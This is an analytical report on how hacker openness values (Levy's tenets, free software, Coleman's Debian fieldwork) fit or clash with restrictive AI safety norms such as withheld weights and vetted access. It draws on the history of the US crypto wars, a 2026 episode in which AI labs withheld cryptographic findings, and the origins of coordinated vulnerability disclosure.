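# Hacker Openness Ethics and AI Safety Norms: Where They Conflict and Where They Help

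## What hackers value and what AI safety norms ask of them

Hacker ethics are the values common among people who enjoy understanding and changing technical systems in skilled, playful ways. Such a hacker may be a student, a volunteer or a company's programmer, and need not have broken any law. The values took shape around a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s. In the 1980s they helped inspire the movement for free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share. "Open source" refers to nearly the same software, but the case for it is more practical. Hackers in this tradition believe that code and knowledge should be shared, and they distrust anyone who claims the authority to stop it.

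AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Much of it is technical work, but some of it consists of norms. Several of these norms require someone to limit who gets a model, a finding or a tool, when they get it, or what they do with it. For example, a company might train a model and keep its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on its own machines. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall them once strangers have copied them.

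Some hacker values plainly conflict with AI safety norms, but others support them. A hacker who resents a gatekeeper will usually also refuse to take the gatekeeper's word that a model is safe, and that refusal can be useful for safety. Hackers have also restrained themselves in the past, keeping to limits that no law forced on them. We need a fairly exact idea of what hackers value to tell which values get in the way of restrictive norms, which help, and when self-restraint has lasted. The evidence for those values is narrower than the usual summaries suggest.

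### Levy's six tenets

Most accounts start from Steven Levy's *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984). Levy, a journalist, reconstructed the lives of about a dozen young men who worked through the night on the TX-0, an early transistor computer at MIT that one person at a time could sit down and use. He inferred six tenets from their behavior. The hackers issued no manifesto, and Levy writes that they "silently agreed upon" the precepts.

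The first tenet is unlimited access to computers, and to anything else that might teach you how the world works. Levy calls it the "Hands-On Imperative". Hackers learn by taking things apart, and they resent any person, barrier or law that stops them. In a perfect hacker world, Levy writes, anyone annoyed by a badly timed traffic light would be welcome to open the control box and try to improve it. He does not discuss what would happen at the junction if the repair went wrong. The same attitude led to a "Midnight Requisitioning Committee", which took relays and diodes from MIT's storerooms at night. Its members were otherwise scrupulously honest and did not think of this as stealing, which Levy calls "a willful blindness".

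The second principle, and the most famous, is "All information should be free." It began for practical reasons. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so people wrote their own tools and left them in a drawer by the console for others to use and improve, which saved anyone from writing the same program twice. Levy adds that some hackers held the belief unconditionally. This difference matters for AI because the practical argument, that sharing lets people fix and improve things, is weaker when the most likely use of a piece of information is to hurt somebody, while the unconditional belief still favors sharing it.

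The third principle is "Mistrust authority—promote decentralization." Its target was IBM, whose machines at MIT stood in roped-off areas that only authorised staff could enter. Levy's hackers objected to bureaucrats both for giving orders and for hiding behind arbitrary rules, unlike the logical rules a program follows. A rule whose reasons are open to inspection could be acceptable to someone who objects only to arbitrariness, but not to someone who objects to being given orders.

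The fourth tenet is that people should judge hackers by their hacking and ignore "bogus criteria such as degrees, age, race, or position". The TX-0 group readily accepted twelve-year-old Peter Deutsch, and did not take people with impressive credentials seriously until they had proved themselves at the console. Levy attributes this to the group's interest in whoever could advance the state of hacking, not to goodness of heart.

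The fifth principle, that you can create art and beauty on a computer, depended in practice on sharing work. For some time the TX-0 hackers competed to write the shortest routine for printing numbers in decimal form. A poor programmer might need a hundred instructions. The group got it down to about fifty and stuck there, until a quiet hacker named Jenson found a different algorithm, did it in forty-six, and posted the code on a bulletin board for everyone to see. The others could admire his routine because he posted it. A norm that keeps work private deprives authors of an audience, which is a real loss for people like Jenson.

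The last value is the belief that computers can change your life for the better. Levy's hackers thought everyone would benefit from computers, and they believed the same of artificial intelligence. AI research and the hacker ethic developed partly in the same place. One of the hackers, Alan Kotok, worked for years on a chess program begun under John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. Levy writes that McCarthy or his colleague Marvin Minsky would regularly wonder aloud whether something was possible, and the hackers would start working on it if it interested them.

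### The ethic written down

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's AI laboratory, turned the unspoken ethic into rules. In the movement's origin story, which Murillo, in *Common Circuits*, retells as a myth in the anthropologist's sense, Stallman wanted to fix a malfunctioning printer and could not get the code that controlled it. In 1985 he set up the Free Software Foundation and published a manifesto arguing that if he liked a program, the golden rule required him to share it. His project, GNU, set out to build a complete free operating system. It defines free software by four freedoms, numbered from zero as programmers like to do. The wording of the first comes from the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, and the others follow the short form on the GNU Project's philosophy page:

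- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study the program and change it, in source code form.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute exact copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute modified versions.

Freedom 0 covers every purpose, so a licence that bans any use, even a plainly bad one, fails the free software definition. Hackers have argued over this for years. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run, copy and retrain it. But weights are a mass of numbers that a programmer can't read like source code, and the developer may keep the training data and code private. Users can then change the model but not fully study it, so they have only part of freedom 1.

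Stallman protected the freedoms by keeping the copyright in his code and allowing everyone to copy and change it, on condition that any version they passed on carried the same terms. Free-software hackers are thus used to conditions on sharing that promote more sharing.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, keeps Levy's six tenets nearly word for word in its *Hacker Ethics* and adds two from the 1980s: "Don't litter other people's data" and "Make public data available, protect private data." The club says the additions came out of intense discussions after some people on the hacker scene offered their know-how to the KGB, the Soviet secret service. It says members had also come to think that breaking into other people's systems did more harm than good. Years later, club spokeswoman Constanze Kurz told the German broadcaster DW that the KGB hack was "an absolute transgression"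 and belonged to another era.

These two lines are the clearest early case of hackers writing limits into their own ethic, which they did after a scandal. One line protects other people's systems from damage. The other protects information about private individuals while supporting the release of information about public bodies. Neither covers information that is dangerous because of what a stranger could do with it, such as a method for attacking a power grid. Restrictive AI norms mostly deal with that kind of information, so a hacker could fully accept both limits and still publish the weights of any model.

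### What Coleman found among Debian developers

The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman studied how hackers applied ideas like these when they had a large organisation to run. She worked mainly with Debian, a project in which more than a thousand volunteers maintain a version of the Linux operating system. Her dissertation, *The social construction of freedom in free and open source software* (2005), is based on fieldwork from January 2001 through May 2003. She attended user-group meetings in a San Francisco Chinatown restaurant, followed mailing lists and chat channels, travelled to conferences, and interned at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. She also collected about seventy life histories, some fifty in person and the rest by email or chat.

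The central idea of Coleman's *Coding Freedom* (2013) is "productive freedom", her term for the institutions, legal devices and moral codes that hackers have built so that they can improve on one another's work, sharpen their skills and practice their craft. The hackers she studied wrote software for many reasons, but they shared a commitment to this freedom. Because it is a freedom to make things, people who value it tend not to be satisfied with paid access to somebody else's AI model, which lets them use the model but not work on it.

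Coleman places this freedom within the liberal political tradition. Hackers used one liberal principle, free speech, to challenge another, intellectual property, by arguing that code is speech. They valued self-development through expression and debate, much as John Stuart Mill did. Many developers told her that nobody should stifle thought, expression or innovation so long as "no one else is hurt".

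That condition could mean that I may publish anything that does not itself injure anyone, or that I should also count the harm other people will foreseeably do with what I publish. Arguments about releasing AI models are nearly always about the second kind of harm. David Banks, reviewing the book for The Society Pages, reports a narrower condition. He describes the developers' consensus as a right to do whatever they like with the software, provided they do not impede others' right to do the same. On that version, the only wrong is closing off the code, and misuse does not count as a violation.

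Coleman found that hackers still held Levy's fourth tenet, on merit, in a considerably more elaborate form. Debian developers said that the project was open to anyone and that people earned respect by contributing. They also thought they owed newcomers the means to compete, meaning source code and documentation, but not much personal help. Even a project this open accepted that some material had to stay closed. In a 2005 dispute over how much Debian explained to its own members, a candidate for project leader defended telling people to go and read the public code. He then acknowledged that legal or other binding obligations kept Debian from publishing everything, and gave the security archive as an example.

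Its members did not reject authority outright either. Coleman describes three ways of making decisions that coexisted uneasily: majority votes, open argument until a rough consensus emerged, and deference to technical guardians who had earned trust through long and able work. Developers worried that guardians would act without consulting anyone. Jokes about secret cabals were common, accusations less so, and people in charge had to keep showing that their intentions were good. This suggests that hackers will tolerate authority if it is earned through visible work and stays open to challenge. A company's safety team that decides in private which models the public may have will struggle to meet either condition, however competent it is.

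Coleman argues that developers commit to their ethics more by taking part in a project than before joining it. Debian tests applicants on its philosophy, and its periodic crises make members restate what they believe and sometimes revise it. If she is right, a community could learn a norm of restraint it did not start with. But she also found that many developers disavowed any politics wider than software freedom, which helped people with opposed convictions work together. Withholding a tool for the sake of society would require members of such a project to take up the kind of question they have agreed to leave alone.

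### Several moralities and one kind of public

By Coleman's own account, Debian does not represent hackers in general very well. In *Hacker Practice*, Coleman and Golub (2008) argue that hacking has at least three overlapping moralities. In the draft that Coleman posted to a mailing list before publication, they call these moralities genres and suggest that hackers move between them as a multilingual speaker changes languages.

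Coleman and Golub call the first crypto-freedom. Its practitioners write encryption software so that individuals can keep secrets from governments and companies, and they trust code to protect privacy better than law does. The second is free software. Stallman disliked secrets on shared machines so much that when MIT's administrators imposed passwords, he urged users to replace theirs with just the return key. The third is the underground of people who break into systems and copy commercial software, and much of their pleasure comes from getting past the barrier. Its members cared little for transparency among themselves. Coleman and Golub quote a description from the hacker magazine *Phrack* of one software-copying circle that admitted newcomers only if an existing member vouched for them.

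That last detail suggests that hackers don't reject controlled access as such, since these hackers ran a strict vetting system themselves. Crypto-freedom also makes secrecy a right, at least for individuals. The three moralities share a dislike of barriers that outsiders put up, but they differ a lot on whether hackers may put up their own.

Christopher Kelty (2008), another anthropologist, argues in *Two Bits* that even without a single creed, such people are held together as a "recursive public", whose members care above all about maintaining, and being able to change, the technical and legal means that let them exist as a public. They argue with one another, as members of any public do, but they also build the systems they use to argue. Their public is "recursive" because this concern extends through layers of technology. A free-software project may depend on an operating system, which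 depends on open protocols, which depend on hardware, and members care about each layer as far down as the project needs openness.

Kelty says that such a public checks the power of states and corporations by producing "actually existing alternatives", where other publics would only protest. So when a company withholds an AI model, we should expect some people to try to build a copy. We should also expect growing alarm as more software comes to depend on AI models that nobody outside a company can alter. But while volunteers can write an operating system, training a leading AI model takes computing power that very few of them could pay for. If their alternative consists of weights that some other company chose to give away, they have little independence from corporate power. Kelty does grant that this independence is provisional.

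### Whom the researchers watched

This evidence comes from a small and particular set of people. Levy's first hackers were about a dozen men at one university. Coleman describes her book as a snapshot of free software between roughly 1998 and 2005, weighted towards North America and Europe, and warns against applying it to all hackers. She notes, for instance, that Chinese hackers tended to be nationalistic, while North American, Latin American and European ones were mostly wary of government. Kelty began his fieldwork around 1997 with a health-care start-up in Boston, then studied media activists in Berlin and IT professionals in Bangalore. He chose the word "geek" over "hacker" to include sympathetic lawyers, activists and entrepreneurs, so his group is broader than Coleman's and harder to compare with it.

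*From Internet Farming to Weapons of the Geek*, a later essay by Coleman, describes a surge of direct action and civil disobedience among hackers, often involving leaks, and ideologies that range from anarchist to libertarian. Murillo, who followed community workshops in San Francisco, Shenzhen and Tokyo between 2013 and 2017, agrees that hackers never had one unified ethic. He grew up with Brazil's free-software movement, which tied software freedom to national self-determination and had little in common with Californian libertarianism. None of these fieldworkers set out to study people who train or release large AI models, so applying their findings to AI is an extrapolation.

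The most serious gap concerns women. Ensmenger (2014), a historian who otherwise admired *Coding Freedom*, objected that the word "gender" appears in it only once, in a footnote. He cites one study that put women at 1.1% of participants in free and open-source projects, compared with around 25% of people in computing overall. Reagle (2012), in *Free as in Sexist?*, reports a figure of 1.5% from a 2006 survey, along with its conclusion that the men in these projects actively, if unconsciously, excluded women. Dunbar-Hester, in *Hacking Diversity*, spent more than five years among activists who were trying to change this and found that they mostly failed. The claim that anyone may join and the best work wins therefore states what hackers believe but poorly describes who took part. This also affects the harm condition, because people judge whether "no one else is hurt" by a tool partly from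 experience, and few of the people most likely to be hurt by some tools were there to judge.

### Six restrictive norms

This report compares hacker values with six AI safety norms. People in AI safety disagree about when each norm's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and few would apply all six to every model.

- Withheld weights: the developer lets people use a model through a website or a paid connection and gives nobody the file.
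- Staged release: the developer publishes a smaller or weaker version first, watches what people do with it, and publishes the full version later.
- Review before publication: someone other than the author considers how others might misuse a paper, dataset or program, and may ask for cuts or a delay.
- Use restrictions: a licence forbids certain purposes, such as surveillance, or certain users.
- Vetted access: the developer checks who people are and what they intend before giving them a model or one of its riskier abilities.
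- Confidential reporting of flaws: whoever finds a weakness tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.

The norms differ in how long they restrict information and who imposes the restriction, and both differences ought to matter to hackers. Staged release and confidential reporting only delay information if everyone keeps their word, while withheld weights and use restrictions may be permanent. We might therefore expect hackers to tolerate a wait with a known end far more readily than a permanent refusal. A researcher who keeps a flaw confidential for ninety days is limiting herself, whereas an applicant for vetted access submits to a company's judgement, so Levy's third tenet counts much more strongly against vetted access.

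The table below sets each value against these norms. It is a hypothesis that the cases will test and could well overturn in part. For example, if communities devoted to freedom zero police harmful uses anyway, that row is wrong, or at least too simple. "Both" means that a value should lead people to resist some norms and support others. Distrust of authority is the clearest example, since it leads people to resist a gatekeeper and also to demand that somebody check a laboratory's safety claims.

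| Hacker value | Where it should resist | Where it should help | Expected role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on access | Withheld weights, vetted access | Produces the people who find flaws worth reporting | Both |
| Free information (with freedoms 1 to 3) | Withheld weights, review before publication, any open-ended secrecy | Little, beyond tolerance of short delays | Likely obstacle |
| Freedom zero | Use restrictions | Little | Likely obstacle |
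| Distrust of authority | Any norm that makes a company or state the gatekeeper | Outside checks on laboratories' safety claims | Both |
| Judgement by merit | Vetting by employer, degree or nationality | Vetting by track record, review by respected peers | Both |
| Craft and recognition | Any delay that hides good work | Confidential reporting, if the finder gets public credit | Both |
| Faith that computers improve life | Withheld weights and staged release, which look like withheld benefits | Little | Likely obstacle |
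| Free speech, if "no one else is hurt" | Review before publication, where harm is indirect or speculative | Limits on tools with visible victims | Both |
| Privacy through encryption | Vetted access that requires proof of identity | Confidential channels for reporting flaws | Both |
| Care for other people's systems and private data | Little | Confidential reporting, limits on tools that expose or harm individuals | Likely ally |
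| Control over one's own infrastructure (the recursive public) | Rules from outside, withheld weights | Rules that the community writes and can amend | Both |

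## Cryptographers and the US government, 1977 to 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on it. In the United States, that work belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret code even while others are listening. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* dates the argument over the public's right to use encryption from that discovery. Since then, American officials have asked cryptographers for restraint through means ranging from a polite invitation to the threat of prison, and cryptographers have responded very differently to each.

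### A letter and a secrecy order

In 1977 the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, planned a symposium with several papers on new cryptographic methods. Joseph Meyer wrote to the society, warning that the talks might expose it and the speakers to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, which treated cryptography with military uses as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress anything, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own.

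Hellman had already asked the NSA which areas of research he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him. A Stanford lawyer then advised him that publishing unclassified research broke no law, though a public talk might count as an export under a broad reading of the export act. The IEEE went ahead, and faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers to make sure they had their universities' legal backing. The government took no action.

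In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, an associate professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told him that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason or end date and mentioned no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the other that October. Levy's hackers despised this kind of rule, but people didn't have to be hackers to object to it, and Davida himself was a professor seeking a patent.

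### The voluntary scheme of 1981

The next dispute was over research funding. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF) about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption system. The NSA thought that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men seek its funding instead. Landau recalls in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the affair made the front page of The New York Times. The NSF funded both men, but required Adleman to submit any potentially classifiable results before publication and wait up to sixty days for a decision.

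Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording. It also thought the clause unnecessary, because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. This let the agency see the results early without giving it the power to block them. Rivest got his grant in 1981, after MIT and the NSF had negotiated different terms.

Meanwhile the American Council on Education had set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered compulsory review but rejected it because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily if nobody forced them.

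The scheme they recommended in its place was a trial, and it worked as follows:

1. The NSA would settle which research areas to cover, after consulting the technical societies.
2. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
3. It would return each manuscript promptly with any proposed cuts, changes or delays, and explain them as far as it could.
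4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
5. Authors and publishers could ignore the outcome, or decline to take part at all.

Davida cast the group's only vote against it and, in a minority report, opposed any restraint on research. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to justify controls.

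By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process, a sizeable share of a field that published fewer than a hundred a year. The NSA saw national security implications in two of them, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases ended. This is fairly good evidence that researchers committed to open publication will accept review when it is quick, comes with reasons and leaves them the final say. It doesn't show that the scheme prevented harm, because the agency never faced an author who refused.

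The NSA worried about the precedent and about reviewing papers while journals were already circulating them. Most of all, it feared a "blockbuster", a radical breakthrough that might slip through review and do serious damage.

It is unclear how the scheme ended, but it seems to have faded away without anyone abolishing it. Wallerstein's description suggests why it would have been hard to keep up. It suited a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, dealing with an agency that understood their mathematics. As more people entered the field, some of them paid by companies, more people had to choose to cooperate. An episode in 1989 showed that a single leak could defeat such an arrangement. Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle and agreed to the agency's request not to publish it. A reviewer who already had a copy gave it to the programmer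 John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### PGP, Clipper and the printed book

In the 1990s the initiative passed to people much closer to the hackers in the previous section whom Coleman and Golub place in the crypto-freedom tradition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong public-key encryption for their email. He hurried because a bill before the Senate urged communications companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages. Copies of PGP soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years for exporting munitions without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

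During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a book. The export rules covered software on a disk but, in practice, not printed books. In 1994 the State Department had told an engineer, Philip Karn, that he could freely export a textbook with encryption code printed in it but needed a licence for a floppy disk holding the same code. Anyone could therefore post the PGP book overseas, scan the pages and rebuild the program. Volunteers in Europe later did this with a newer version that ran to thousands of pages.

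In 1993 the Clinton administration also proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each held half of a spare key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. The NSA had designed the chip's algorithm and kept it secret, so outsiders could not check it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the encryption and disable the police access. By 1996 Shearer was writing of the initiative's failure as settled.

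Officials kept promoting softer versions, under which someone other than the user would hold a spare key. In May 1997 a group of leading cryptographers and computer scientists called that plan risky and impractical. Davidson (1997) reported their criticism in *The Risks of Key Recovery*, a message to the cypherpunks, a mailing list for activists who favored encryption. By then the opposition had spread well beyond activists. New America describes a coalition of industry groups, privacy advocates and technologists from across the political spectrum. The companies in it were losing sales because of the export rules.

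In January 2000 the government relaxed most of these restrictions. Companies could sell strong encryption to most of the world after a technical review, and anyone could publish encryption source code on the internet after notifying the government. Debian, the volunteer project that Coleman studied, had kept its encryption packages on servers outside the United States and soon moved them into its main archive.

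### How "code is speech" became an argument and a conviction

The export rules applied to technical data as well as to devices. As the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains, officials had used them to restrict academic talks at open meetings inside the United States, on the theory that a foreigner who could hear the data might export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, ran into these rules in 1992. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him he needed a licence. With help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation he sued, and the argument in *Bernstein v. United States* went roughly like this:

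1. Programmers write source code for one another to read as well as for machines to run, and a cryptographer can often state an idea more exactly in code than in English.
2. Publishing source code is therefore expression, which the First Amendment protects.
3. A rule that makes authors get an official's permission before they publish is a prior restraint, the kind of censorship American courts tolerate least.
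4. Courts allow such a rule only with strict safeguards, such as firm deadlines and prompt review by a judge, and the export rules lacked them.

A district judge accepted in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein. But the court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. This celebrated victory for "code is speech" is therefore not a binding precedent. The two judges had also stressed that their decision was narrow, and declined to hold that all software is expressive. The argument that source code is speech depends on people being able to read it, so it would be harder to make for an AI model's weights.

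Hackers came to hold the idea more firmly than the courts did. Coleman gives it a chapter of *Coding Freedom*, and *If Code Is Law, Then Coders Are Lawyers*, James Grimmelmann's 2012 review of the book, summarises her explanation of the change. In the early 2000s free-software developers faced a new American copyright law that banned tools for getting round copy protection. Film studios sued people who had posted DeCSS, a short program that unlocked DVDs, and in 2001 the FBI arrested a visiting Russian programmer, Dmitry Sklyarov, over software that unlocked electronic books. Many developers were already used to drafting licences and arguing over their wording, so they took up the legal fight with some skill.

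The slogan also matched their daily experience, since they already expressed themselves through elegant algorithms and joked with one another in the comments of their programs. One of them, Seth Schoen, rewrote DeCSS as a long series of haiku, so anyone who wanted to ban the program had to explain why this would not mean banning a poem.

In 2001 an appeals court agreed that DeCSS was speech but upheld the ban on it, because the ban targeted what the program did when run. Someone who came to believe that code is speech while fighting film studios will probably see that ruling as a betrayal, and may well hear a request to withhold an AI model as a request for censorship.

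### December 2026

The old dispute returned in 2026 with the parties in different roles. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that officials had briefed the company and said he could not yet give the details. He told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two older families of public-key encryption.

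Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) came forward as the finders. They said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some deployed cryptography while testing unreleased models. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

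According to VandeHei, officials also asked the companies to pause this line of work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Reuters, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, Anthropic as early as October. The same sources say the NSA is considering further rules and had already shown them to the companies. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. As of 7 December, nobody had reported whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

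The first look resembles the 1981 scheme, but nothing reported so far includes that scheme's appeal or its right to ignore the agency. One of the sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, which they could then no longer read. Davida's fear that voluntary review would become compulsory looks better founded than it did in 1982, although more than forty years have passed and the rules may never take effect.

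Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, agrees with the government about holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use while people assess them and prepare defenses. But she opposes slowing the research itself, which the government also wants. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that cryptography became strong through decades of open attack and review, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to make these decisions.

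Goldwasser's distinction between discovery and disclosure is useful but imperfect. If spies can copy a result from a company's computers, making the discovery already carries some of the risk of publishing it. The officials' worry about theft is therefore a serious objection, but it is also a reason to improve the companies' security, which would protect the findings without stopping the work.

### Did restriction fail and openness make everyone safer?

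*Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann, Landau and colleagues, 2015) gives the evidence for this usual reading of the 1990s. Police had predicted that they would lose access to evidence unless companies built in a way for them to read everything. The government dropped the idea, innovation on the internet flourished, and police found ways to reach far more data than before. Several of these researchers had fought the original proposals, so they are hardly neutral, but the loss of access that police predicted did not happen.

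The export rules did work for a while, though. For much of the decade they led American companies to ship deliberately weak encryption abroad. In 2015, fifteen years after the restriction ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak version and that attackers could trick browsers into using it. This lasting weakness counts against the export rules, but it doesn't show that restrictions have no effect.

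Openness has a mixed record too. The NSA began helping to secure private communications in the mid-1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (Landau, 2015), but in the 2000s it also promoted an algorithm that was insecure against the agency itself. The algorithm was public, so anyone could inspect it, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that it could contain a back door. Some companies still kept using it until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

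The best evidence against keeping research secret for long comes from Britain. Mathematicians at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it classified. Academics in the United States discovered it independently within a few years. Secrecy delayed the field's biggest discovery, the kind of breakthrough the NSA feared, by less than a decade.

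So the moral holds for a tool like PGP, which many people want, one programmer can write and anyone can copy for free. The December findings are different because they seem to have required a leading AI model and a great deal of computing power. Three companies can agree to a pause, which thousands of programmers never could. Still, the independent security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and he expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway.

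### Is cryptography a special case?

People who want more restraint in AI often reply that cryptography is a poor guide, because publishing it mostly helps defenders. This argument has some merit. As early as 1981, researchers at SRI argued in a report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, that weak civilian systems might be a growing threat to national security. Unlike PGP, a method for making a pathogen would give most of its readers no way to protect themselves.

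However, cryptographers also break codes, and who benefits from a published attack depends on what it breaks. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither affected any system in production. Defenders could drop or repair HAWK before anyone relied on it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding attacks, because the world is only now choosing its next generation of standards. Green made an exception for the case where AI breaks all the hard problems on which public-key encryption could rest.

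The December weaknesses are in systems that people already use, and publishing the method would help whoever acted on it first. Some of the damage would also be permanent. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and no upgrade can protect a message already recorded. Findings like these make cryptography look much more like the rest of AI safety, and the companies treated them that way. They published attacks in July but concealed them in December, and the main difference was that people depended on the systems broken in December.

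Hackers are quick to notice that concealment forces outsiders to take the finders' word. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A subtler speed-up, like the one on AES, may need a formal proof and experts to confirm that the proof addresses the right question. While the December methods stay secret, the public can make neither check. It has the word of two rival companies, backed by British officials who confirmed that the discovery exists and by Prince, whose company had been briefed. That is better than the unexplained order Davida received, but people still have to trust authorities they cannot check.

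How long the secret can last also matters. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models are about ninety days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Even the companies that found the weaknesses need until the first half of 2027 to finish replacing their own encryption, and most organisations will surely take longer. If those estimates are right, secrecy alone cannot protect everyone until they have switched, and a long pause might let a rival find the next weakness first. Withholding the method while urging everyone to upgrade makes sense on that timetable. Stopping the research is much harder to justify, unless the companies' security is so weak that others would soon steal whatever they find.

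## How security researchers came to delay publication

Cryptographers settled how much to publish by arguing with a government, while people who look for security flaws in software argued mostly with software companies and one another. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read other people's email or take over a machine. Whoever finds one can tell the company that made the program, tell everyone, or keep quiet and use it. In the 1990s many hackers insisted on telling everyone. By the early 2000s many of them had accepted coordinated disclosure, telling the company first and the public later. No law required this, and the practice has lasted for more than twenty years.

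### Closed lists and Bugtraq

Carnegie Mellon University set up a Computer Emergency Response Team in 1988, after a self-copying program knocked out much of the early internet. The team, now CERT/CC, has coordinated reports of flaws ever since, according to its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In the early years, the process was very secretive. Someone who found a flaw sent it in, waited for the team to process it, and eventually saw a vague advisory that sometimes left out details. Experts also traded details on closed mailing lists, which were no help to ordinary system administrators.

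In *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), Goerzen and Coleman, the anthropologist who studied Debian, reconstructed what happened next from archives and dozens of interviews. Their abridged version, *From subversives to CEOs*, starts with Scott Chasin opening a public mailing list called Bugtraq on 5 November 1993. Chasin wrote in his welcome message that the list was for recognising and preventing security holes, not for breaking into systems. At first nobody moderated it. The first archived post discussed a recent CERT advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the poster for giving him what he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". Soon people at NASA and at universities were writing to the same list as unaffiliated hackers.

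Publishing the details of a flaw to everyone at once became known as full disclosure. Jeremy Rauch, in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999), set out the case for it, and other hackers made much the same argument:

1. A flaw exists from the moment someone writes the faulty code, so the person who reports it does not create the danger.
2. Attackers often know about it already, sometimes months or years before the company does.
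3. Administrators need the details to check their own machines and to protect them until a fix arrives.
4. A company that hears about a flaw in private has little reason to hurry.

*Hacking Security*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes how companies dismissed private reports as "theoretical" and told customers that the only threat came from hackers. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Most of the security community agreed that it exploited a flaw. Microsoft replied that there was no flaw and that customers should protect their administrator accounts.

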